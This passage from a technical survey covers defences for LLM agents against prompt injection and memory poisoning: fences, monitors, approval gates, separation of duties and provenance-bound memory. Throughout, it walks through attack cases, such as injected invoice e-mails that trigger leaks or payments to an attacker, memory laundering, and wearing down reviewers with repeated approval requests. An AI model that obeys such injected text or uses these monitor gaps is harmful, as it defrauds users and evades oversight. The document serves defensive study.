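- The model can reach tools and untrusted text only through the monitor, and the attacker cannot write to any source the plan treats as trusted. Tools return only whether the monitor allowed the call, which excludes a search engine run by the attacker.

Within these limits, the theorem covers every plan, every text the attacker might write and every way the model might interpret it. After the first untrusted read, the monitor refuses every injected call. A refused call doesn't change what the attacker sees or the monitor's state. The reference agent can therefore wait while the real agent attempts the call, and then both continue with the plan. So each run of the real agent matches a run of the reference agent in which the attacker sees the same things.

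The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents, in about 31,600 lines of code. Claude Code helped write the proofs, but this matters little because Isabelle checks every step. Isabelle cannot check whether the conditions describe a real system.

A fence can also block legitimate work. If the plan is to read the supplier's e-mail and then reply, withdrawing the e-mail tool prevents the reply. Relative security does not measure this loss, and even a monitor that refuses every call satisfies it, because the reference agent has the same monitor and is blocked too.

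An agent that processes e-mailed invoices needs its tools back for each new invoice. If the monitor restores them while the previous e-mail is still in the model's context, an instruction in that e-mail can cause the model to use them. The monitor can safely restore the tools only in a fresh session, after the runtime has cleared everything the model retained from untrusted text.

### Early, middle and late fences

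In some plans, an explicit step called a lock withdraws a tool, instead of the monitor doing so automatically. The lock's place in the plan matters. Suppose the research agent can send e-mail and plans to read the supplier's message, then look up the highest price the company would pay.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected instruction could send |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Lock, read the e-mail, look up the price | Nothing |
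| Middle | Read the e-mail, lock, look up the price | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Late | Read the e-mail, look up the price, lock | The agent's memory and the price |

The middle fence may be unsafe even though the agent does not yet have the price when it locks the tool. The agent may still hold other secrets from an earlier task, and the model can act on the e-mail as soon as it reads it.

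Relative security was first developed for processors that run instructions ahead of time, where attacks such as Spectre can extract secrets. A processor can put a barrier just before the instruction that would leak. This does not work for agents, because an injected instruction can add a new leaking call at any point after the agent reads the instruction.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Approval lets an agent use a tool after the agent has read untrusted text. Suppose an employee approves the research agent's reply to the supplier, and the approval allows one use of the e-mail tool. Before the agent sends the reply, an injected instruction can cause it to e-mail the supplier the highest price the company would pay. The monitor allows this e-mail because an approval exists, then blocks the reply the employee wanted to send because the approval has been used.

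If the employee approves the exact recipient and text instead, an injected call can only send the approved reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that this is secure for all injected instructions to send messages, provided the model eventually stops obeying them and the attacker cannot see timing. If the attacker can see timing, a small leak remains. If the secret is identical to the approved reply, the injected call would go out slightly before the planned one, and the attacker could learn that the two match.

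Other limits have similar gaps. If the monitor allows one message per run, an injected call can use up that allowance before the agent sends the intended message, unless the agent sends it before reading anything untrusted. A list of permitted web addresses stops an agent from putting a secret in a URL, but an injected instruction could still tell it to fetch a permitted newsletter if the secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. Anyone who can see whether the newsletter request arrived then learns whether the secret is 0.

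Removing a tool can even turn a secure verdict into an insecure one. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker on purpose, and an injection sends the same secret by another route. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the monitor withdraws the tool that the plan uses, the reference agent stops revealing the secret. The injected leak then makes the verdict insecure, although the agent reveals no more than before.

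### Unwanted payments and teams of agents

Relative security covers only leaks, so it can miss an unwanted payment that leaks nothing. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore defines relative integrity, which compares an agent's actions with those of a reference agent. The comparison uses a record of each run's trusted inputs and actions, in order. Whenever untrusted text changes the agent's record, the reference agent must be able to produce the same record from some untrusted text, which may be different.

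Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest e-mail. The agent fails if it obeys an instruction in the invoice to "also pay Mallory £1000", because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. It also fails if it obeys an instruction to delete the e-mail. But it passes if it obeys "change the payee to Mallory", because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice named Mallory as the payee.

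An agent that pays into the attacker's account would therefore satisfy relative integrity if the company's plan takes the account number from the invoice. Dongol treats this as a weakness that the company should fix in the plan. If the plan took the number from the supplier register, no invoice could make the reference agent pay the attacker, and an agent that did pay the attacker would violate relative integrity.

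The order of events also matters. If an attacker delays a payment until after the user has written "cancel", the agent receives the same inputs and makes the same payment as in an ordinary run, but in a different order. A reference agent that respects cancellations could not make the payment after that message, so the agent fails.

An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe, because one reference run may reproduce the leak and a different run the action. Relative robustness requires the same reference runs to reproduce both. Dongol gives an example from Secret Network, which runs confidential transfers inside a protected area of a processor. An attacker can simulate a transfer without completing it and learn whether the sender's balance covers the amount. This attack passes both tests because, in the reference system, a completed transfer reveals the same fact and an uncompleted one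 has no effect. Only relative robustness rejects it, because no reference run reveals the fact without completing the transfer. The fence theorem extends to both new properties.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* excludes multi-agent systems and agents whose model chooses every step, so its theorem does not cover the invoice team. A fence on the research agent does not restrict the payments agent, which never opens the e-mail. If the payments agent treats the shared record as trusted, its fence will not activate, and the attacker can write to a source that the theorem assumes the attacker cannot change. If it treats the record as untrusted, the fence withdraws the payment tool. The company would then need either a payment plan that does not read the e-mail's contents or an approval for each exact payment.

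### Four monitors with real models

A gate on tool calls has to decide how closely to inspect each call. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four monitors on 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools. Five of the tools read data, and the other seven have effects such as sending e-mail, running shell commands or changing the settings of industrial equipment.

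The simplest monitor checks only whether the task allows the tool. Two others also check the call's arguments, but only one of them guards against tricks such as disguised web addresses and file paths. The strictest permits only the specific actions the agent's task requires and stops the agent from sending out confidential data it has read.

The researchers ran two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks for each defence. They also tested three defences that rely on a model: a warning in the prompt, spotlighting (which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it) and a detector (the same model asked to classify text). The table shows how often the agent proposed the attacker's action and how often that action took effect.

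| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: took effect | 7B: proposed | 7B: took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
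| Task-specific permissions | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-specific permissions, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With task-specific permissions, the models kept proposing the attacker's actions, but few took effect. All 14 successful attacks, 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings and wrote a false one. Checking the arguments more carefully could not have prevented this, because the call was allowed. The same problem arises if the research agent writes a false account number in a field it may edit.

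The naive and hardened checks performed almost equally because these attacks did not vary their arguments to get past a check. The researchers also tested 33 working variants directly against the monitors, without a language model. The list of allowed tools let through 27, the naive checks 18, the hardened checks 6, and the task-specific permissions 1.

The strictest monitor did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks the larger model completed. With the smaller model, completion rose from 50 to 71 per cent, because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model took by mistake even when it was not under attack. Each of these rates comes from only 78 runs.

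The low attack rates are partly a result of how the test was designed. The permissions matched the list that the researchers used to decide which actions were unauthorised, but a company would have to write its own list without knowing the correct answers in advance. The test also used small models and attackers that did not adapt, so the rates are weak evidence of how current frontier models would perform.

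### Human approval in simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues tested human approval in simulation, without a real model or human reviewer. Their simulated reviewers start with a 90 per cent chance of catching a harmful action and become less reliable as their workload grows and an agent repeats its requests. The simulated compromised agent tries every attack in the researchers' collection.

With the strictest monitor in place, this agent caused unauthorised effects in 23.1 per cent of simulated runs, none of them severe. Requiring a person to approve only severe actions made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked those. Also requiring approval for less serious actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the rate to 8.7 per cent. This broader rule led to 0.57 approval requests per task in ordinary use.

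Without a monitor, the compromised agent achieved a severe effect in every simulated run by asking until a reviewer made a mistake. Even a reviewer who never tires would be vulnerable to this. If each harmful request has an independent 10 per cent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

A fixed limit on requests helps more than asking the reviewer to be careful. When the simulation automatically refused every request after the first, severe effects fell from 100 to 17.3 per cent of runs, and ordinary task completion fell by about 4 percentage points. The exact figures depend on the simulated reviewer, but a limit helps because fewer requests mean fewer chances for a mistaken approval. A payment gate could allow one request per invoice and refuse any others until an employee reopens the case.

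### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no single party both proposes and approves a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a deterministic gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the record. If the gate can't decide, it refers the action to a person, and a lack of response counts as a refusal.

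Jing first tested whether a model could replace the gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were told in a prompt to require explicit approval for anything dangerous, and each judged 150 cases five times. Of the 2,250 attempts, 2,249 completed and 2,164 gave a readable decision. The models permitted 78.1 per cent of openly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of disguised ones.

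These figures include requests for confirmation as permissions, on the assumption that the agent would approve its own request, so the models approved fewer actions outright than the figures suggest. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100 per cent on dangerous operations includes such requests, and it asked for confirmation in about a third of all cases. The results therefore describe a system with no independent approver and would be too pessimistic for one in which a careful person answers each request.

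The test gives clearer evidence of inconsistency. At their least random setting, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A company that tested a model once on each case could easily misjudge how it would behave the next time.

#### Approvals that cannot be reused or altered

Jing's gate issues each approval for the exact bytes of the file that will run, and each approval works only once. An earlier version checked only a description of the planned action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and run the new version. In tests of seven such changes, two deleted a decoy file before the fix and none did afterward. Another early version let an agent reuse an old approval because nothing recorded that it had been used.

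A payment approval should cover the saved payment order, not the invoice record, because the order is the equivalent of the exact bytes.

#### How much the sandbox contributed

Jing tested the system with 117 disguised commands that could run. With no gate, 98.3 per cent got through. A gate that looked for forbidden text reduced this to 43.6 per cent, and the full set of rules and approvals reduced it to 30.8 per cent. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where a program can write, reduced it to 7.7 per cent. The rules often missed a path when it was written in a different way, but the sandbox checks the file the operating system finally reaches.

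The 7.7 per cent comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran commands against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The model had predicted five entirely different commands, so the similar rates offer limited reassurance. One of the commands that took effect deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox did not restrict deletions on other drives. Removing the sandbox let through 45 more of the 88 commands that the experiment could compare, which is better evidence that the sandbox helps.

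The complete system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because they needed to write outside its permitted area. Matching the gate's rules to the sandbox's should recover some of these tasks.

The design assumes that the approver is independent of the requesting agent, and the study excludes collusion between agents. If the payments agent could create a second agent and have it approve the payment, an attacker who controlled the payments agent would control both. The gate should therefore accept approvals only from identities that the requesting agent cannot create or instruct.

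### Learned defences and combined layers

Learned defences can take meaning into account, which fixed rules on tool calls cannot. A classifier might flag a pressure report that contradicts the readings or an invoice with unusual wording, even if every field has a permitted value. Learned defences also don't require anyone to list every dangerous action in advance. In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, combining spotlighting with a detector stopped every attack on the larger model, including the false reports that the strictest monitor let through.

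The same detector performed worse with the smaller model, where adding it and spotlighting to the strictest monitor reduced ordinary task completion from 71 to 44 per cent. With the larger model, the combination did not measurably reduce completion. Attackers have defeated many learned defences by adapting to them, even though those defences had stopped almost every attack in earlier tests.

Jing argues for using both fixed rules and a model as checks because they tend to fail on different attacks. Fixed rules can miss a command written in an unusual way, even if a model would understand it. A model can accept a claim that somebody has authorised an action, but the claim has no effect on a rule that checks for a valid approval. Jing did not test the combination.

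A filter that removes instructions from e-mails before the agent reads them could make a fence unnecessary, but the relative-security proof for this design assumes that nothing the filter passes on can act as an instruction. A parser that extracts only an amount and a currency from a fixed format could plausibly meet that condition. A model trained to clean up free text may work well in practice, but there is no proof that it always meets the condition.

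### Multiplying the layers' failure rates

A system with several imperfect layers can still have a numerical bound if each layer comes with a contract, a stated limit on how often it fails. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ mean that the first, second and third layers fail to stop an attack. The probability that all three fail is

P(F₁ and F₂ and F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₁ and F₂).

Suppose an e-mail filter misses 10 per cent of fraudulent invoices, the agents act on 30 per cent of those it misses, and the payment gate allows 5 per cent of the resulting payments. Then

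0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0015,

or 15 fraudulent payments for every 10,000 fraudulent invoices.

The second and third rates have to be conditional. Each must describe the attacks that got past the earlier layers. A developer who tests each layer separately and multiplies the results is assuming that the layers fail independently, and they may not. The invoices that get past the filter may be the ones that contain no instruction, only a false account number. If agents copy 90 per cent of these numbers and the gate allows half of the resulting payments, the result is

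0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.045,

or 450 payments for every 10,000 invoices, which is 30 times as many. The filter is no worse than before, but the attacks it misses are also the hardest for the other layers to stop.

Conditional rates remove the need to assume independence, but they still depend on the mix of attacks tested. In the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the strictest monitor let through 12 of about 131 proposed attacks, or 9 per cent. All 12 came from the false-report task. If the researchers divided their 156 attacks evenly among the 13 tasks, that task had 12 attacks and the monitor missed them all. An attacker who knew this would choose only that task, raising the monitor's failure rate from 9 to 100 per cent.

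A proved layer can set one factor to zero for a class of attacks. If the gate can never pay an account outside the supplier register, the product is zero for payments to those accounts, even if the filter and the agents always fail. Payments to the wrong account inside the register need a separate estimate.

### AgentKernel and a growing trusted base

Combining layers also adds to the software that has to work correctly. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that controls identity, incoming text, memory and tool use. An agent can reach its language model, tools and storage only through three interfaces that the system controls. Permissions can only shrink, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's signed prompts, and are limited to what the developer, the operator and the current context all allow. Before a tool runs, the system also installs a list of permitted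 files and network addresses in the host operating system. The list applies to every process the tool starts, so a malicious tool cannot avoid it by launching another program.

According to the security analysis, the trusted computing base consists of a central identity registry, the agent kernel, the three interfaces, the part of the host operating system that enforces the lists, and the cryptography. Elsewhere, the paper also includes the logic of all four areas of control, which contains an LLM classifier that looks for manipulative text and an LLM validator that judges whether an unclear or high-impact action matches the user's goal.

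Some guarantees do not depend on these models. If the classifier misses an injected instruction, the host operating system can still stop a tool from opening a forbidden file. The validator runs only when fixed rules pass a decision to it, and it may ask a person to confirm. But if the validator can approve a payment on its own, the payment's safety depends on the validator's judgement, so the company should let the validator refuse payments but not approve them.

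The layers also share information, so a mistake in identity or memory labels can lead to overly broad permissions later, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. They label each memory entry according to the parts of the conversation that support it, instead of giving the whole session its worst label. This reduces label creep, but an attacker can write text that blurs where one source ends and another begins. If the system attributes the false account number to the supplier's contract instead of the e-mail, the number enters memory as trusted, and a payments agent that retrieves it weeks later has no warning that it came from a stranger.

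## Binding the authority of a stored memory to its origin

Memory poisoning is an attack that plants text for an agent to store in one session and act on in a later one. In an example from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), an agent researching a task reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction as a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list.

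A restriction on the agent's tools would not stop this. It might remove the e-mail tool when the agent opens the web page, but the next session starts with the tool restored and the note still in memory. FIDES and SPA can store a trust label beside the text, but the label has to stay correct as agents and tools rewrite, copy and repeat the text.

### How text loses its untrusted origin

Louck calls this loss laundering and describes three ways it can happen. Suppose an attacker sends the company a forged e-mail with a new account number for supplier S-42.

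- The agent summarises the e-mail. Its note reads "S-42 has moved to account 9905513874", which looks harmless, and the memory system lists the agent as the author.
- A trusted tool echoes the e-mail. The agent passes it to the company's document converter, which returns the same number, now labelled as the output of a trusted tool.
- The attacker manufactures agreement by repeating the number in a second e-mail and on a forged web page. A system that counts matching memories finds three that agree.

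Suppose a defence D gives each memory a level of authority, from untrusted through agent to trusted. Louck calls D malleable if there is some memory x and some sequence τ of these steps for which

D(τ(x)) > D(x).

The memory then has more authority than before, although nobody trusted has vouched for it.

### TMA-NM

Louck's design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), places a deterministic monitor between the agent and its memory and tools. When the agent stores something, the monitor records the channel it came through. Text from the user or an authenticated tool may support a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data out. The agent's own notes may only inform its answers. Text from outside cannot support an action, even if it contains the words "bank-confirmed".

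As in FIDES, anything made from untrusted text is also untrusted, so the agent's note about the forged e-mail remains untrusted even though the agent reworded it. The monitor cannot inspect what happens inside a tool, so it treats a tool's output as untrusted if any of the inputs were. This stops the echo but adds to label creep. If the agent takes the supplier's name from the e-mail and looks it up in the supplier register, the monitor marks the register's genuine answer as untrusted too.

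An untrusted value can gain authority in two ways: two independent trusted sources confirm it, or the user authorises the exact action. Sources count as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to different administrative domains and do not draw on the same underlying data. Each user authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and can be used only once.

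The monitor also logs its decisions in a hash chain. The log helps with investigations but does not block attacks. Removing it did not change the attack success rate in Louck's tests.

### Deciding on the changed account number

TMA-NM protects the memory of a single agent, so suppose one agent handles the whole invoice. It proposes to pay 4,200 euros to account 9905513874, and the monitor applies this rule:

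1. Look for untrusted memories that led the agent to this account number. If there are none, allow the payment.
2. Otherwise, count the independent trusted sources that confirm the number. If there are at least two, allow the payment.
3. Otherwise, look for an unused authorisation of this exact payment. If there is one, mark it as used and allow the payment.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

| Support for the new account number | Decision |
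|---|---|
| The forged e-mail and the agent's note about it | Refuse |
| Two forged e-mails and a forged web page | Refuse |
| The e-mail and the supplier register | Refuse unless an employee authorises the payment |
| The e-mail, the supplier register and the bank's check of the account holder | Pay |
| The e-mail and an employee's authorisation of this exact payment | Pay once |

If the supplier has changed banks, the company can update the register after a phone call, and the bank's check is the second confirmation. But the register is not an independent source if somebody updated it from the forged e-mail.

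The rule's first step allows the payment if the monitor finds no untrusted memory behind it, but the monitor can miss one. Louck acknowledges that an agent could assemble a value from several fragments without the monitor tracing it back to them. In one set of tests, the monitor traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the number. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register avoids the problem, because it does not depend on how the agent got the number.

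The two-source requirement also applies only when untrusted text is involved. If an attacker takes over the register and the agent reads the false number from it, the first step finds no untrusted text and allows the payment based on one source.

### Three theorems about a small model

The security property is that no memory of untrusted origin causes a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources have confirmed the memory or the user has authorised that action. Louck checked three claims about this property with TLC, the model checker that Khan also used. The checked model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two confirmations.

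- Judging a memory by its text, or by links that depend on its text, is not enough. TLC found a failure in three steps: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
- Recording the origin at the time of writing is necessary. With this turned off, TLC found a violation.
- Authority bound to origin, with the two ways of raising it, is sufficient. TLC found no violation in any of the 3,270 states the model can reach.

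One counterexample is enough to show that a gate can fail, so the failure TLC found also matters for larger systems. The claim that recorded origins are necessary applies only to this design, because the counterexample doesn't show that every possible design would fail without them.

To extend the sufficiency result beyond three slots and two sessions, Louck had TLC start from every state in the small model that satisfies a certain condition, including states that could never arise, and confirm that no single step breaks the condition. The rest of the argument is by hand. A write fills only an empty slot. A paraphrase changes only text and links, which the gate ignores. Raising a memory's authority requires two independent sources, and acting requires the gate's permission. None of these facts depends on the number of slots or sessions.

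This argument is persuasive, but no proof assistant has checked it for memories of arbitrary size. All three results also assume that the monitor labels every origin correctly, so they do not cover an attacker who gets outside text into the memory through a trusted channel.

### Attack rates with and without TMA-NM

Louck tested five configurations on eight language models from six vendors. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

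| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the text for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each memory derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking capabilities, but trusting all memory | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts of each kind, which puts the true success rate of attacks like these below about 2 per cent. Like PatchBoard's zeros for invalid edits, these results mainly confirm that the code follows its rule. Louck also reproduced four published attacks, which succeeded in 38.2 per cent of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with TMA-NM.

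TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed. Without any way to raise a memory's authority, the share of tasks completed fell from 96 to 77 per cent. When a legitimate action lacked confirmation, the monitor always asked the user. Louck leaves open how often a company would have two independent sources for a routine action, and so how many confirmation requests its employees would get.

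In another experiment, the attacker controlled trusted sources. The attack failed with one compromised source but succeeded in 67 per cent of runs with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero.

The comparison with other defences is less reliable, because Louck built the test versions of those defences. The capability-tracking version, which stands in for CaMeL and FIDES, treats everything in memory as trusted, so it could not stop even a direct attack. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that this failure does not show that every version of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. The formal model of FIDES does label stored data.

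The version that traces derivations treats a memory as trusted when it cannot establish the origin. In a smaller test, Louck changed it to refuse trust in these cases, and the success rate of attacks that relied on a summary fell from 78 per cent to zero. Attacks echoed through a trusted tool still succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and the stricter version blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

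Louck, the preprint's only author, designed both the defence and the benchmark, so independent replication would be valuable. The paper excludes memory shared across agents, so to use TMA-NM, the invoice team would have to ensure that an origin label recorded for one agent's memory stays correct when another agent reads it.

### PerMIT and community endorsement

PerMIT, described in an October 2026 preprint, is a memory system that lets users share what they have confirmed. It trusts only text that the user types and exact values that someone accepts at a confirmation gate. It treats all tool output as untrusted, so text from an e-mail stays untrusted even when a trusted tool repeats it.

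PerMIT also hides untrusted text from the main agent. As in CaMeL, a quarantined model reads the untrusted memory, and the main agent receives only a handle, which works like a hidden variable in FIDES. The main agent can still choose each step as it goes. If it passes a handle for an account number to the payment tool, the gate shows the exact number, its source and the user's request. A person or a language model then accepts or rejects it.

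Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about one user's memory. Action Integrity guarantees that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exact text the user typed or exact text that somebody confirmed for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted content. Write D for the complete record of what the gate displayed and decided, and B for the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

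D(run 1) = D(run 2) implies B(run 1) = B(run 2).

Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing what the gate displays or what somebody decides there. The theorem does not cover timing.

Lean checked the core of both theorems for runs of any length. The proofs use two of Lean's standard axioms, propositional extensionality (two statements are equal if each implies the other) and quotient soundness (related objects are equal once a proof has grouped them together). The assumptions about the system matter more in practice. Labels must match the real source, stored entries must never change, and the gate must display values faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value really intends it for that tool, which may not be true of a tired employee or a language model that an attacker has fooled.

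Once somebody has confirmed a value for the payment tool in PerMIT, the agent can use it there again without asking. The approval is not tied to the task or to the other values in the call, so a payment could combine an account number approved for one invoice with an amount approved for another. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation would prevent this.

No attack succeeded on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory, when a language model made the gate's decisions. But those models also rejected between 3 and 34 per cent of legitimate requests.

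#### How the community votes

When users share memories, each confirmation also counts as a vote for that exact combination of text and tool. After N votes from different identities, the entry becomes community-confirmed, and others can use it without a further check. A rejection freezes the entry and sends it to a panel of up to k later users, and m acceptances from the panel clear it.

Suppose the attacker controls f identities, s of which can sit on the panel, and an honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry with probability q. In simplified form, the chance that the entry becomes community-confirmed in one attempt is at most

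(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − s of k − s honest panel members accept it).

The live tests used N = 10, k = 31 and m = 20. If the attacker has three identities, all able to sit on the panel, and honest reviewers catch 80 per cent of poisoned entries, the bound is about 1 in 64,000. If they catch only half, the bound rises to 18 per cent, and almost all of that comes from the panel's part of the formula. Requiring more votes would barely help, because N does not appear in that part.

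Jiang and colleagues proved this bound on paper but not in Lean. It depends on limiting the number of identities an attacker can hold and on reviewers being able to recognise poison. To limit identities, a community would need something like SAGA's check that each applicant is human. People at other companies cannot independently check S-42's account number, so q could be close to zero for payment details. Community votes seem better suited to practical knowledge that users can test for themselves.

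The live experiment was of that kind, with up to 90 agents building a shared knowledge base for telecom support. None of the 12 planted injections became community-confirmed, but a test this small is compatible with a true rate of up to 22 per cent. All the agents in a run used the same model family, so reviewers may have tended to miss the same attacks. In the paper's simulations, correlated mistakes raised the risk. The shared knowledge clearly improved task scores for two of the three model families. Unfiltered knowledge gave higher average scores for all three, but that comparison did not measure resistance to attack.

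### MAPLE-Guard: scoring the risk of private and shared memories

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed for teams of agents that keep private memories as well as a shared one. It checks a memory when an agent writes or retrieves it, when it moves from a private store to the shared one, and when another agent reuses it. The checks use fixed text patterns, stored metadata and arithmetic, with no language model.

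The guard combines eight warning signs, each between 0 and 1, into a risk score. The weights are:

| Warning sign | Weight |
|---|---|
| An untrusted source | 0.24 |
| A history of passing between agents or stores | 0.20 |
| A claim to be verified | 0.14 |
| Instructions about how to use the memory | 0.14 |
| Text that ties a question to a particular answer | 0.12 |
| Trigger phrases | 0.10 |
| The same answer in many retrieved memories | 0.04 |
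| Low trust in the agent that wrote it | 0.02 |

A score of 0.48 blocks retrieval, and 0.34 blocks a move to the shared store. Source and history together contribute at most 0.44, so they can't reach the retrieval threshold by themselves. A false account number in ordinary wording could therefore reach the agent that stored it, unless one of the guard's separate rules catches it. Moving the number to the shared store is harder, because the guard refuses to move any memory marked as external, whatever its score. That rule protects the invoice team more reliably than the score does, as long as the memory stays marked as external.

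Checking memories before they become shared also made the team much more accurate in tests. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, removing the check on moves to the shared store cut the share of tasks the team got right from 73.6 to 60.0 per cent. On a simplified version of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that use apps, the team got 88.4 per cent right with the full guard and 65.0 per cent with a version that checked only retrieval.

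These results depend on feedback a company may not have. A company that pays a forged invoice, for example, may not learn of the mistake for weeks. In the tests, the guard received the benchmark's result after each task, showing whether the team's answer was correct, and adjusted its trust in the memories used. Without this feedback, the 88.4 per cent fell to 67.7 per cent. The tests also used only attackers who were unaware of the guard.

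Xiong and colleagues also tested PIGuard, a trained detector of injected instructions. With the Gemma model, PIGuard got 60.5 per cent of tasks right on one benchmark of tool attacks, compared with 33.3 per cent for MAPLE-Guard. On LongMemEval, the two together scored 69.6 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for PIGuard alone and 42.3 per cent for MAPLE-Guard alone.

### Why blocking actions does not protect answers

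TMA-NM lets untrusted memories inform answers, because an answer is not a consequential action. Suppose an employee asks the agent whether S-42 has changed banks. The agent retrieves its note about the forged e-mail and answers yes, giving the attacker's account number. The employee then authorises the payment. The monitor allows it because the authorisation is valid and comes from a trusted user, even though the note itself could not have authorised the payment. Louck recommends showing where a memory came from beside any answer that uses it, which helps if the employee notices and checks.

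False memories can also make an assistant much less useful without causing any action. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this on Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a language model wrote three short, ordinary-looking exchanges that stated a wrong answer. One gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20.

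These 360 false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the stored text, and they reduced the share of correct answers from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first in the search results for every question. Aegis screens everything before storing it, and the same screening caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions in another test. It rejected none of the false memories, because they contained no instructions. Detecting that 15 was wrong would have required the correct number for comparison.

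Aegis also ranks memories by trust, adding a weighted trust score to a weighted measure of similarity to the question. A memory from the user's own conversations has a trust score of 0.7 and one from outside has 0. With the standard weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the trust score can outweigh a difference in similarity of up to

0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175.

The false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. The ranking therefore made no measurable difference, and accuracy was 0.317.

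Raising the weight of trust to 0.35 and lowering the weight of similarity to 0.45 increased the limit to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 0.475. But with these weights, the ranking excluded nearly all outside text, true or false. Karunanidhi tested the effect of this exclusion by marking the memories that held the correct answers as untrusted and planting no false ones. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042, because none of the correct memories reached the model. An attacker could exploit this by getting a system to label genuine information as untrusted.

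Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of search results that can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering those results' scores, but has not tested this. With such a limit, a search could still return some memories from untrusted sources, whether true or false.

PerMIT's gate protects answers better because the main agent cannot read an outside memory until somebody confirms it. The user can probably correct the number of playlists at the gate, but an employee would still have to check S-42's new account number with the supplier, as with CaMeL's approval requests.

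## Admitting only proved results: proof assistants as shared checkers

TMA-NM and PerMIT base trust in a stored claim on its origin. If a claim comes with a proof that a program can check, its origin doesn't matter. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or a language model writes a statement and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from Lean's rules.

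Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, so proof assistants suit the division of labour that Lampson and colleagues described, in which an unreliable program searches for an answer and a simple one checks it. Lean's own automation is also untrusted. If a faulty tool builds an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. A language model can replace such a tool, even if it guesses or tries to cheat.

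### Three submissions to a shared library

Suppose the company's payment program subtracts a supplier's credit note from the invoice, and several agents are trying to prove that the program works. They share a library of lemmas, smaller results that later proofs can use. One agent submits the three theorems below. `Nat` is Lean's type for whole numbers from zero up, used here for amounts in euros.

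```lean
def payment (invoice credit : Nat) : Nat :=
  invoice - credit

theorem never_more (invoice credit : Nat) :
    payment invoice credit ≤ invoice :=
  Nat.sub_le invoice credit

theorem balances (invoice credit : Nat) :
    payment invoice credit + credit = invoice := by
  unfold payment; omega

theorem balances_safely (invoice credit : Nat)
    (h : credit < 0) :
    payment invoice credit + credit = invoice :=
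  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero credit)
```

Lean accepts `never_more`, which states that a credit note never increases the payment. Other agents can now use it without rereading its proof.

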